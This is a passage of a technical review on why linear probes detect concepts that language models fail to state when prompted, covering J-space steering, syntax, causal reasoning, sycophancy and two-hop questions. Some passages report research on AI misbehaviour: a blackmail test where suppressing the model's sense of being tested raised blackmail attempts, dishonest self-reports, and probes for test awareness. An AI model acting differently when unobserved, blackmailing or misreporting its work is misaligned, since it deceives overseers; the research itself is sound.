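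A second experiment uses probes to study intermediate concepts that the model needs but never states, such as China when a question describes the country without naming it. For each concept, the researchers averaged the activations over prompts that imply it in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the intermediate concepts. This is the simplest form of the difference-of-averages probe. About 10% to 15% of the probe's variance was in the J-space.

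Swapping along the J-space component changed the final answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, close to the 60% for J-lens vectors. Swapping along the remainder did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers clamped the J-space. So the remainder, which is the larger part of the representation, has some influence, but most of it seems to pass through the J-space. However, clamping also keeps the original concept at full strength in every later layer. That alone could preserve the original answer, so the 6% may understate the remainder's influence.

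Gurnee and colleagues examined the model's weights to find out why these directions have such influence. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the model amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads are also unusually good at copying J-space contents between positions. When the researchers disabled the top 1% of these heads, Sonnet 4.5 reported a concept they had inserted into its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%. Disabling the same number of random heads did not lower the rate.

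### A count that guides line breaks

If a model can use a concept without holding it in the J-space, some tasks should depend on the concept but not on the J-space. A model that continues a text with lines of roughly equal length has to track how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages and set three tasks for each: continue the text, say how long a line is, and give the first letter of that number written as a word.

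The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. While it continued one of the passages, no number appeared among the top J-lens tokens at any position, yet it broke the line in about the right place. When the model was asked for the length, numbers appeared at 20 positions and it answered "46". Numbers appeared at even more positions when it had to name the first letter, F, although it never output a number.

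The researchers then swapped each number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties. The reported length became 65 and the first letter became S, but the line break stayed where it was. The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the J-space contains no number, the swap exchanges two amounts close to zero and changes very little. It is more informative that the count entered the J-space when a question required it.

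A parallel experiment avoids this problem. The model was given a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answers when it was asked to name the language or a famous author in that language, for whom it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the passage. The researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the model could attend to the unaltered Spanish passage in every task. It did so when continuing the text and apparently relied on the J-space when naming the language.

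The wording of a question also affects what enters the J-space while the model reads. Before one passage, the researchers asked the model either for the next word or for that word's part of speech. When asked for the next word, the model correctly gave an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the J-lens only when it was asked for the part of speech.

### What this may mean for probes

None of these experiments compares a probe with a prompt on questions the model gets wrong. What follows is therefore an inference from them, one that Gurnee and colleagues don't make.

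A probe has no reason to favour the J-space. Suppose that activations have just two entries, the first inside the J-space and the second outside it, and that cases with the concept differ from cases without it by (1, 3) on average. A difference-of-averages probe then has w = (1, 3), and a tenth of its variance is in the J-space, about the same as for the probes above. The two kinds of case differ in score by

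1×1 + 3×3 = 10

Now suppose that some prompt fails to bring the concept into the J-space, so that the difference shrinks to (0, 3). The scores still differ by 9, so the probe works almost as well as before. But an answer that depends on the first entry can't reflect the difference, which would produce a probe–prompt gap.

In one of Anthropic's experiments, probes and the J-lens gave different results. The researchers built probes for four properties of a text, including its verb tense and its programming language, and removed each probe's J-space component. Real past-tense sentences raised the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. When the model read JavaScript with an instruction to imagine that it was Python, "python" rose in the J-lens but the reading of the probe for Python code hardly moved. The instruction's mention of Python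 may explain that rise, since other tests in the study found that mentioning a concept is often enough to bring it into the J-space. This explanation doesn't apply to the tense result.

Some probes may depend on the J-space more than my two-entry example suggests, because the weights a probe learns also depend on how noisy each direction is. A probe could give more weight to a small, clean signal inside the J-space than to a large, noisy one outside it.

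A more serious difficulty for this view is that in a prompted readout the model is asked for the concept. In these experiments, the character count entered the J-space as soon as a question required it, and the model then reported it correctly. The view can explain a gap between probes and prompts only if something keeps the concept out of the J-space even when the model is asked for it. Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space, so they can't explain when it would fail to enter.

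Training can evidently change what enters the J-space. Researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask, then tested it without interruptions. Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" became more prominent in the J-space, and the model's score for dishonest reports about its own work fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Deleting the J-lens vectors for these and related words raised the score to 0.22.

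Some prompted answers may not need the J-space. In another test, the researchers deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was likely to output. Accuracy on two-step reasoning fell to near zero, but accuracy on sentiment classification, multiple-choice knowledge questions and grammaticality judgements hardly changed. Many of the gaps between probes and prompts involve classifications like these, where a concept's absence from the J-space might not reduce accuracy.

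A researcher could test the inference on items where a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong. If the concept's word ranks as high in the J-lens on those items as on items the model answers correctly, this explanation fails for the wrong answers. If the word is missing from the J-lens, adding its J-lens vector should correct the answers.

The J-lens also detects concepts that go unstated only because nobody asks about them. While Sonnet 4.5 was still reading a test scenario that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens. Deleting the vectors for these and similar words reduced the share of responses that called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model was using a concept that it could express and often did, so a probe that detected the concept in a response that didn't mention it would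 still have found something the model could report.

### Separate directions for the right answer and the chosen one

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) reached a similar view using trained probes and open models. At each layer, they trained two probes on the same activations. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. With four options, each probe has four weight vectors, which together define a subspace, a flat region of activation space with up to four dimensions.

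The two subspaces pointed in quite different directions. The average angle between matched directions was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and close to 90° in later ones, about what random subspaces would give. For Llama 3.1 8B, the knowledge probe and the model disagreed more on benchmarks with larger angles, with a rank correlation of 0.98 over eight benchmarks. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.62, which could be due to chance with so few benchmarks.

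Two signals can rise and fall together even when the angle between their directions is large, or even a right angle, because the activations can vary along both directions at once. On a second measure, which takes the actual activations into account, the similarity between the subspaces was 0.4 to 0.8, where 1 is full agreement.

To connect the two, Park and colleagues change the activation so that the prediction probe gives each option the score that the knowledge probe gives it. They make the smallest change that achieves this. With a single option, the formula is

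h′ = h + (k − p) w/(w·w)

where k is the knowledge score, p the prediction score and w the prediction probe's weights. If h = (−1, 2), and the prediction score is the first entry and the knowledge score the second, then p = −1, k = 2 and h′ = (2, 2). The edited activation has the same score for both.

The size of the gap, and how much of it the edit closed, varied widely between benchmarks. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B when the researchers edited six layers:

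| Benchmark | Model | Model with edit | Knowledge probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

On Qwen 2.5 7B, the edit raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 58.8% to 64.1%, but the probe reached 80.1%. On benchmarks of academic knowledge, the gap between the probe and the model's answers was small for both models. On science and technology questions, for example, the probe was only 0.2 points better than either model. If models often stored facts in a form they couldn't use when answering, one would expect to see a gap on these benchmarks.

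The gaps were largest on questions with a regularity that a probe can learn from its labels. About half the BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option 13% to 27% of the time, and the probe chose it 38% to 51% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that a bias toward definite answers overrides the information the model has encoded. But a probe trained on these labels would learn to choose "undetermined" more often regardless of what the model had encoded about each question.

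The edit doesn't distinguish these two possibilities. It writes the knowledge probe's scores into directions that control the answer, and it would raise accuracy just as well if the scores came from a classifier that reads only the text. It does show that the prediction directions affect what the model says. These directions do more than raise the score of a particular answer symbol, since they were 65° to 70° away from the unembedding directions for the answer symbols.

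Tests on other datasets gave mixed results. Probes trained on one benchmark often didn't help on another, as one would expect if they had learned something specific to each dataset. But probes trained on TruthfulQA increased agreement on BBQ-Age by 5.7 points, even though TruthfulQA labels its options with numbers and BBQ-Age uses letters. When Qwen had to answer TruthfulQA questions in its own words, the edit raised accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2%.

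*HARP* (2025) proposes a simpler division, splitting the last layer's activation into a part that the unembedding turns into token scores and a part with minimal influence on them. It says the second part encodes the model's reasoning. A probe on this activation could use both parts. However, the model may still be able to use the information in the second part, because earlier layers might have held the same information in a form that later layers could use.

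### Circularity, single tokens and replication

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-lens by its effect on the output, so its success at changing the output partly follows from the definition. This partly explains the contrast between 59% and 5% for reporting a chosen item, because splitting off the directions with the strongest average effect on words will leave a remainder with a weaker effect. But the definition gives no reason to expect the results on reasoning, where "ant" led to the answer 6, and swapping languages changed the choice of author but left the continuation in Spanish.

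The lens also covers mainly single-token concepts. Sonnet 4.5's J-lens represents "blackmail" only by its fragment "black". Researchers often probe for properties with no one-word name, such as whether a request needs outside information, and the model might still be able to report such a property even if the lens doesn't show it. The failed swaps of number words are similarly ambiguous, since either the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space or its representation of them doesn't match the vectors for those tokens.

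For longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens. They averaged the activations from passages where a given word would come next, subtracted the average for other words, and corrected for how activations usually vary. This is a standard way to fit a linear probe, here using the model's upcoming word as the label. Unlike the J-lens, the template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes gave the final answer early.

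Even for single tokens, the J-lens lists concepts without the relations between them. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together whether or not the model had connected them. Gurnee and colleagues add that they can't make sense of some lists or predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond to the study, including Dehaene and Naccache, the two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired it. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) calls the study a landmark and notes that a model's reports about itself can be wrong. It cites earlier work in which a model's description of how it adds numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. A model can report a concept that reaches the J-space, but the report may not accurately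 describe the computation.

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Claude, because that requires access to its activations. The company has released its code and prompts, and others have applied the lens to open models. In the invited commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on one such model. The code repository *JLence* reimplements the method for Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example.

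This view depends on experiments that split a concept vector in two, which are much harder to repeat than applying the lens to a model. Most of the measured gaps between probes and prompts come from smaller models, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether smaller models have as rich a J-space as the Claude models, or any at all.

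## The view that the concept loses to a competing answer or arrives too late

On this view, the concept influences the answer, but a stronger default outweighs it. In "John promised Mary to leave", the default is to name the nearest noun, Mary, as the one who leaves. A related claim is that the model works out the concept only after the layers that would use it have run.

Competition is possible because the residual stream is a sum. If we ignore normalisation, the answer margin is roughly the total of what each layer contributes:

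m = u·c₁ + u·c₂ + …

Here cᵢ is the vector that layer i adds at the last position, and u is the unembedding vector for "John" minus the one for "Mary". Suppose some layers compute who is leaving and together add +2 to the margin, while others promote the nearest noun and together add −3. The margin is then −1, so the model outputs "Mary", although a probe that detects the +2 contribution would output "John".

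A default that pushes every item equally only shifts the threshold, while one that varies from item to item, such as common sense or a user's opinion, can also change how the model ranks the items.

### Who leaves when John promises Mary to leave

Lu and colleagues tested the nearest-noun default with 48 sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German. Half are like "John told Mary to leave", where Mary leaves (object control). The other half are like "John promised Mary to leave", where John leaves (subject control). A model that always picks the noun nearest to "leave" gets object control right and subject control wrong.

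They scored seven models in three ways. For behaviour, they compared the probabilities of the two possible answers, which were either replies to a question about who leaves or paraphrases of the sentence. For the logit lens, they compared the two names' scores at every layer, without asking a question, and kept the best layer. For the probe, they trained linear classifiers at every layer on five combinations of the activations at the two names and the verb "leave", and kept the best classifier.

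In every model, the probe did at least as well as the lens, and the lens at least as well as the average behaviour. The largest gap was in Qwen3-0.6B Instruct's answers to questions about subject control, where Lu and colleagues report 0.250 for behaviour, 0.667 for the lens and 0.903 for the probe. The lens figure is identical to the model's score on all 48 sentences, so it may not be specific to the 24 subject-control ones. A gap remained in the larger Qwen3-14B Instruct, which scored 0.583 on subject-control paraphrases, compared with 1.000 for the probe. The model scored 0.958 on object-control paraphrases.

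Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode who is leaving, but that the final decoding step prefers a surface shortcut. Their breakdown by type of sentence supports this for the larger model only:

| Model and format | Object control, model | Subject control, model | Subject control, probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B Base, question | 0.375 | 0.708 | 0.931 |
| 0.6B Instruct, question | 0.583 | 0.250 | 0.903 |
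| 14B Instruct, question | 0.833 | 0.792 | 1.000 |
| 14B Instruct, paraphrase | 0.958 | 0.583 | 1.000 |

The 0.6B Base model does worse on object control, where the nearer noun is right, which is the opposite of what a nearest-noun default would produce. The 0.6B Instruct model picked the nearer noun for 58% of the object-control questions and 75% of the subject-control ones, where that noun is wrong. If it had encoded who was leaving and a default had merely outweighed this, it should have picked the nearer noun more often on object control. The 14B model does show this pattern on paraphrases, choosing the nearer noun 96% of the time when it was right and 42% when it was wrong.

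The probe's success in the small models is also doubtful. The correct label depends only on the main verb, so a probe can succeed by recognising "promised" without detecting who leaves. Lu and colleagues checked this by removing every sentence with a given verb from the training data and testing the probe on those sentences. On subject control, the 0.6B Instruct probe fell from 0.903 to 0.472, and the probes for all six smaller models lost between 0.42 and 0.67. The 14B probe fell only from 0.986 to 0.972. The study's most striking gap occurs in the small models, so it is the weakest evidence that a model encodes a concept and then ignores it.

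The 14B probe evidently recovers something that verbs like "promised" share across the three languages, but this could still be a property of the verb. Telling the two kinds of verb apart is a step towards working out that John leaves, but a model could do so without completing the inference.

The 14B result also gives little evidence that the failure happens at the last step. Over all 48 sentences, the model's average accuracy and the best lens score are both 0.792. If the right name had ranked first in the output format until the final step discarded it, some layer's lens score should have been well above the model's accuracy. The result fits better with the concept being lost before the output map, or being held in a form that the map doesn't fit. However, equal averages don't show that the lens and the answers fail on the same sentences.

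Much of the 14B model's gap may come from the question format. When Lu and colleagues presented the options in both orders and averaged the scores, the model reached 0.938 on subject control in one format and 0.958 in another, so it could use the information in its answers under some prompts. With the same procedure, the 0.6B Instruct model's overall accuracy was still only 0.500 and 0.562.

All these numbers come from a small sample. One sentence changes a subject-control score by about four points, and the 95% confidence intervals for individual scores are 0.23 to 0.42 wide. Picking the best layer also makes a high score by chance more likely. Random guessing on 48 items would score at least 0.667 about 1.5% of the time, but the best of Qwen3-0.6B's 28 layers could reach that score by chance as much as a third of the time.

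### When the prompt contradicts common sense

*Causal Tongue-Tie* tests a default that varies from item to item. It uses 80 questions from CLADDER, a causal reasoning benchmark. Their prompts support answers that contradict common sense, as in an imaginary world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The researchers trained a linear probe only on stories that agree with common sense, then applied it to the 80 questions. Across Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and two 7-billion-parameter models from other families, the probe scored at least 0.969, while the models' Yes–No answers scored between 0.350 and 0.525.

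The paper explains the failures as answers reverting to common sense, but its numbers don't fit that well. The commonsense answer to these questions is wrong by design, so a model that always gave it would score close to 0, while guessing or always giving the same answer would score about 0.5. Two of the models answered Yes to every question and scored 0.475, the share of questions whose correct answer is Yes. The others answered Yes between 19% and 95% of the time, so a shifted threshold for answering Yes explains at least some of the failures.

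Questions where the evidence and common sense agree test the explanation better. A model that falls back on common sense should get them right, but Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored only 0.537 on them, compared with 0.500 on questions where the two conflict, so its answers to these prompts followed neither the story nor common sense.

The same model showed the clearest reversal on a different wording, where it scored 0.175. But the correct answer to every question with that wording was Yes, so a general tendency not to affirm causal claims would also produce a low score. A bias against the word "Yes" is an unlikely cause, because accuracy stayed below 0.4 when the answer options were True and False, the Chinese words for yes and no, or letters.

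The same model scored 1.000 when asked to choose between two directions, such as "smoking causes cancer" and "cancer causes smoking". *Causal Tongue-Tie* takes this as evidence that the Yes–No format is at fault. The correct direction was always option A, though the model didn't choose A regardless of what it meant. When A meant "Yes", the model chose it only about 38% of the time. A more serious problem is that common sense alone can give the right direction in a case like smoking and cancer, so the question about direction removes the conflict as well as the Yes–No format.

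The researchers acknowledge that the probe's label for causal direction is partly confounded with question format. Each question about whether a cause produces an effect has a reversed version that asks whether the effect produces the cause, so a probe could score well by detecting which version it was given. Scores such as 0.994, which is 159 out of 160, suggest that the researchers tested the probe on both versions, so its accuracy and the model's may not cover the same 80 items. A probe trained on one wording of the questions and tested on another had an average accuracy of 0.672.

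In a stricter set of artificial stories, which separates direct causes from common causes and mere correlations, the probe on Qwen 2.5 14B and the model's own answers were both right every time. This fits the competition view, because stories about abstract variables have no common-sense answer to compete with the correct one. But it also means that the best-controlled test in the paper shows no gap between probe and model to explain.

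The paper also reports interventions at layer 27 of Qwen 2.5 7B. For the 42 contrary questions that the model got wrong, the researchers replaced the activation at the last token with one from a commonsense question that the model had answered correctly. The model then got 57% of them right, compared with 31% after a random replacement. Layer 27 is the final layer, so the patched model just outputs the commonsense question's answer, which is correct whenever the two questions share an answer. The interventions therefore can't show where in the model the competing answer prevailed over the evidence.

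### Stored knowledge against the text of the prompt

Better evidence of competition comes from prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. GPT-J, for example, followed a false text by continuing it with "Oslo", although the stored fact remained recoverable. If stored knowledge and text compete, a model should follow the text less often when it has learned the fact better. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found this in five models when the prompt drew on both stored knowledge and the text. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a fact's popularity lowered the odds of following the text by 31% to 40%. A Llama model followed the text 85% of the time for the facts it was least certain of and 54% for those it was most certain of.

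*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identified attention heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve the stored answer (memory heads) and others that copy the answer in the text (context heads). *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict, and in which the effects of several interventions didn't always add up. Disabling one group of heads therefore may not reliably make the model give the other group's answer. Disabling a head can show that it matters for one set of prompts, but not that it always promotes the answer from the same source.

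A model might also settle the conflict before any such heads compete. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studied models that had to follow either the prompt's text or their own prior knowledge, depending on which was requested. In models that did this well, but not in those that did it poorly, the two choices had distinct values along a single direction in the activations. A wrong answer could therefore mean that the model chose the wrong source, not that the right source was too weak. In that case, changing the choice of source would fix the error without strengthening the right answer.

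### Late layers and insistent users

A stronger claim is that the right answer is ahead until late layers override it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues this for counting the characters in a word, a task language models often get wrong. Probes recovered the count from the activations, while the logit lens showed later layers increasingly lowering the correct number relative to wrong ones. Almost all of the effect at the end came from the final feed-forward layer, which removed about 7.5% of the correct answer's probability. A drop of that size changes the model's answer only when the correct number has a small lead, and the effect varied a lot between words.

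In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a wrong opinion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to multiple-choice questions. Seven open models of about 7 billion parameters agreed with the user 64% of the time on average. To find the layers at which this happened, the researchers used the logit lens to score the four answer letters at each layer, then scaled the scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest 1.

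In Llama 3.1 8B, the right and wrong letters scored about the same in the first ten layers, whether or not the user gave an opinion. The right letter then pulled ahead if the user gave no opinion, but otherwise the user's letter took the lead at around layer 19 of 32. Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but they also observe that the right letter never gained a strong lead when the user gave an opinion. This suggests that the opinion prevented a preference for the right letter from forming. The lens may also have missed knowledge held in another format. A probe trained on the correct answer could have found it, but the researchers did not train one.

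Their patching experiment doesn't distinguish prevention from override. Swapping activations between runs with and without the opinion made Llama agree with the user more or less often, as expected, but they swapped them at layer 32, the last layer. By then, the activation largely determines the next token, so the swap mostly transfers one run's answer to the other.

The depth of the crossover also differs between models. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) attributed a wrong hint to a board-certified physician and looked for the first layer from which the hinted letter stayed ahead of the correct one by at least five percentage points. It was layer 17 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 28 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 29 in Qwen3 8B. Layer 17 is halfway through Llama, so the crossover doesn't come late in every model. In Gemma, the same hint from less authoritative people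 produced no crossover, whereas Wang and colleagues found that a user's claimed expertise made almost no difference.

Probes could show whether a model still encodes the right answer when it outputs a wrong one, and the one available result suggests that it often doesn't. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) trained a probe to read the correct letter from prompts without pressure, then applied it unchanged to prompts in which other agents unanimously backed a wrong letter. In three of the strongest conditions, the model adopted the agents' answer on more than 97% of questions, and the probe's accuracy at layer 32 was between 0.005 and 0.015, far below the 0.25 expected from guessing. The probe was reading the wrong letter too, so its readings hardly differed from the model's answers. However, activations at such a late layer may mainly encode the letter the model is about to output, and a probe in a middle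 layer could give a different result.

In an audio model, the wrong concept can also become dominant early. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined 73 clips that the model answered correctly from the sound but wrongly from its own written caption. With the caption, the wrong concept typically became dominant at about the depth where right answers first emerge, and it stayed dominant. Those captions had left out the decisive sound, so the model had no right answer to suppress. Other wrong answers that seem to override a right one may also result from missing information, so comparing probes with prompts requires items where a probe finds the right concept.

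User pressure seems to matter least where the model's knowledge is strongest. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that eight models almost always stuck to well-established facts, whatever tactic the user tried. On puzzles, they gave in more often when it took more clues to refute the user's answer. In those cases the model may never have worked out the right answer, so there would be no encoded concept for the user's opinion to override.

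### Facts that arrive after the layers that need them

The claim about timing mainly concerns two-step questions, where the second step needs the result of the first. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied this with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model must first identify John Lennon, whom the prompt doesn't name, and then retrieve Yoko Ono.

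They studied six Llama and Pythia models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They focused on cases where the model correctly completed two single-fact prompts, such as "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is", but failed on the combined prompt, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They used a method called Patchscopes to find out what an activation encodes. It copies the activation into a second prompt that leads the model to name and describe an entity. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the activation probably encoded him.

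Using Patchscopes, Biran and colleagues usually decoded Lennon from the early layers, at the last token of "Imagine", and Yoko Ono mostly from the middle and upper layers, at the end of the prompt. They infer that the model retrieves the two facts in different groups of layers. A model may store the fact about Lennon's spouse in early layers that have already run by the time it identifies Lennon. This fits Anthropic's finding that swapping an unspoken intermediate concept takes effect earlier than swapping the answer.

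Back-patching tests the idea by letting the model use its early layers again. A researcher saves an activation from a later layer, runs the same prompt again, and puts the saved activation into an earlier layer at the same position. The model then continues as usual, with no added information about the right answer. For example, the activation from layer 20 could go into layer 8, so that layers 9 to 20 process it once more.

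Back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. A question counts as repaired if any pair of layers works, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs to try. Producing "Yoko Ono" purely by chance is unlikely, but disturbing the computation could also suppress the wrong answer and let the correct one through if it was a close second. The rates show that some extra pass through the layers can produce the answer, but not how often any particular pass would. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical method, because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

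The timing of the first step gives the explanation mixed support. If failures happen because the model identifies Lennon too late, he should first appear in a later layer when the answer is wrong. In Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes first found the intermediate entity at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. The delay was smaller in three other models, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the entity appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

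How far this explains a probe–prompt gap depends on which concept the probe is for. A probe for John Lennon and a prompt asking for his spouse measure different concepts, so the probe could succeed while the model answers wrongly. A true gap requires the final answer to be recoverable. Patchscopes found that answer at the end of the prompt in 33% to 65% of the cases the model got wrong. But Patchscopes can insert an activation into an earlier layer than it came from, which gives the model extra layers to finish the second step, so some of those answers may not have existed in the original run.

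Later work has tried to let models use concepts that arrive too late. *Auto-Patching* (2025) moved activations between layers on two-step questions. With the distance fixed at five layers, accuracy was highest when the activations came from around layers 10 to 12. *Back Attention* (2025) changed the architecture so that lower layers could attend to activations from higher ones. On an arithmetic task, a one-layer transformer with this change performed about as well as an ordinary two-layer one, which shows that reusing later activations can substitute for depth in a very small model.

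*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) disputes the strict order of steps. It explains back-patching as compensation for weak recall in the early layers. An activation from deeper in the model makes the second fact more likely to surface, whether or not the model had to finish the first step beforehand. On this account, the main problem is that the combined question activates the second fact too weakly, rather than too late. Successful back-patching is compatible with both explanations, so it alone doesn't show which is correct.

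Lu and colleagues also propose a delay for their syntax task. They replaced a sentence's activations with those from a donor sentence of the same language and type, and compared donors the model had answered correctly with donors it had answered wrongly. In two base models, the replacement helped most within about two layers of where the probe worked best. In two instruction-tuned models, it helped most ten layers after that point, at layer 26 in the 0.6B model and layer 27 in the 14B one. Lu and colleagues infer that information about who is leaving becomes available to a probe well before the output can use it.

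Steering along the probe's direction changed none of the 0.6B Instruct model's answers in the intended way, which is consistent with that account. But the patching effects are erratic: for object-control questions, the same model's advantage from correct donors was −0.35 at layers 22 to 24 and +0.35 at layer 26. With at most 24 sentences of each type, such swings could be noise, and a ten-layer delay in two models needs to be replicated on a larger set.

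## Does a prompt change what is encoded, or only what is read out?

Comparing a probe with a prompted answer assumes that both read the same state, but the two often come from different runs. A researcher may train a probe on activations from statements alone, then ask the model about those statements in a prompt that adds instructions, examples or a user's opinion. If the prompt changes only what is read out, the concept is encoded the same way in both runs, and a difference between the probe's result and the model's answer means that the model failed to use or express the concept. If the prompt changes the encoding, the probe and the answer measure different states, and the results could differ even if the model reads out its own state perfectly.

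The four explanations of the gap don't all depend equally on this assumption. Two of them, that the model loses the concept at the answer step and that it holds the concept in a form the output doesn't read, require the concept to be present while the model is answering. The competition explanation works whether or not the right answer is encoded, since a user's opinion might outweigh an encoded answer or stop the model from encoding one. If the prompt removes the concept, a probe trained under another prompt has found something the model couldn't have used when it produced the answer, which is a version of the first explanation.

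An encoding can also change its form without losing any information. Suppose activations have two entries, and true statements differ from false ones by (1, 0) under one prompt and by (0, 1) under another. A probe trained and tested under the same prompt would succeed, but one trained under the first prompt and tested under the second would do no better than guessing.

The answer depends partly on where the prompt is placed, because tokens can't attend to later tokens. A question placed after a text can't change the activations at the text's own tokens, only those from the question onwards. An instruction placed before the text can change both.

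### Instructions before and after the text

*Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* (Waldis, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested both placements on five yes–no tasks with 5,000 items each. The model judged whether a sentence is grammatical, whether it contains a stereotype, whether its reasoning makes sense, whether it fits common knowledge, and whether the last sentence of a short story fits the events before it. A third kind of prompt replaced the instruction with four labelled examples. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

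The researchers trained linear probes at every layer to predict the correct judgement, using the average activation over either the text's tokens or the output tokens. The text probes were most accurate at around layer 15 and the output probes at around layer 17. Changing the kind of prompt changed accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points for the text probes and 2.2 points for the output probes. When the text comes before the instruction, its activations can't depend on the instruction, so the models evidently encode much of the information needed for these judgements before they process the instruction.

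The probes' accuracy on the output tokens also correlated with the accuracy of the models' answers (Kendall rank correlation 0.62), while their accuracy on the text's tokens did not (−0.15). The first correlation may be inflated because, if the output tokens include the answer word itself, a probe can read the model's answer directly from that word. The output probes agreed with the answers most in the early layers, as would be expected if they were reading the answer word.

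To test causes, Waldis and colleagues blocked attention to the instruction, and in other runs they changed the instruction itself. The figures are changes in percentage points from the ordinary instruction-first prompt:

| Change | Probe on the text | Probe on the output | Model's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The text can't attend to the instruction | −0.8 | Little change | −4.0 |
| Nothing after the instruction can attend to it | −0.8 | −3.0 | −58.0 |
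| The instruction asks how often the letter "a" occurs | −2.0 | −10.0 | Not comparable |
| "Yes" and "no" swap meanings | Little change | Little change | −20.9 |

The fall of 58 points is weak evidence about the concept, even though it looks like the strongest evidence that instructions work through the output. The models averaged about 66% with the ordinary prompt, so their accuracy fell to roughly 8% on tasks where guessing yes or no would give 50%. Most of the replies can't have been "yes" or "no". Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that the block also removes the model's cue about the answer format, and they treat the fall as an upper bound.

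The question about the letter "a" is more informative. The original judgement remained nearly as readable at the text, but the output probe's score fell by 10 points, so the prompt did change what the model encoded at the output. When the meanings of "yes" and "no" were swapped, the judgement stayed readable at both the text and the output, but the answers got much worse, as one would expect if the models failed to connect the judgement to the right word.

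One result counts against the conclusion that instructions do not change how the text is encoded. On the grammar task, blocking attention from the text to the instruction lowered the accuracy of the answers by 13 points. The output could still attend to the instruction directly, so the loss must have come through changed activations at the text. Probes on the text lost at most 2 points, so the instruction had changed something there that the model used but the probes barely detected. The same block raised accuracy by 6 points on the story task and had very little effect on the reasoning and common-knowledge tasks.

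The prompts also changed which items the models got right. The two instruction prompts led to the same answer on 77% of items, but they matched the prompt with examples on only 60% and 58%. By comparison, two prompts that were each right 65% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on about 55%. The probes on the text gave much more consistent predictions across prompts. When a probe on the text disagreed with the model's answer, the probe was usually right.

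The difference between text and output held in all three model families, and it grew with model size in Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The results show that the judgement remains about equally recoverable from the text. But Waldis and colleagues don't report training a probe under one prompt and testing it under another, so their results don't establish whether the judgement stays in the same direction.

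### Directions that change with the prompt

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) compares directions across prompts for another concept, whether the model is being tested. Noël wrote six introductions that announce a test, such as a supervised trial, and six that describe ordinary use, such as a private chat. He put each introduction before the same task texts and paired every test introduction with every ordinary one, which gave 36 pairs. Each pair's direction is the average activation with the test introduction minus the average activation with the ordinary one.

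The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Across ten models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, directions built from the same pair of introductions but different task texts had a similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs had a similarity of 0.375, an angle of about 68°. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to something common to all pairs, 39.9% to the particular test introduction and 31.5% to the particular ordinary introduction.

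The figure of 0.375 probably overstates how much two unrelated prompts share, because it includes pairs that have one introduction in common. If the directions are about equally long, the variance shares imply a similarity of about 0.27 for pairs with no introduction in common. A probe along one of these directions would register about a quarter of the shift that the other pair produces. It could still classify well if the activations vary little along that direction for other reasons. Noël measured how much the directions overlap but did not measure how accurate a trained probe remains across prompts.

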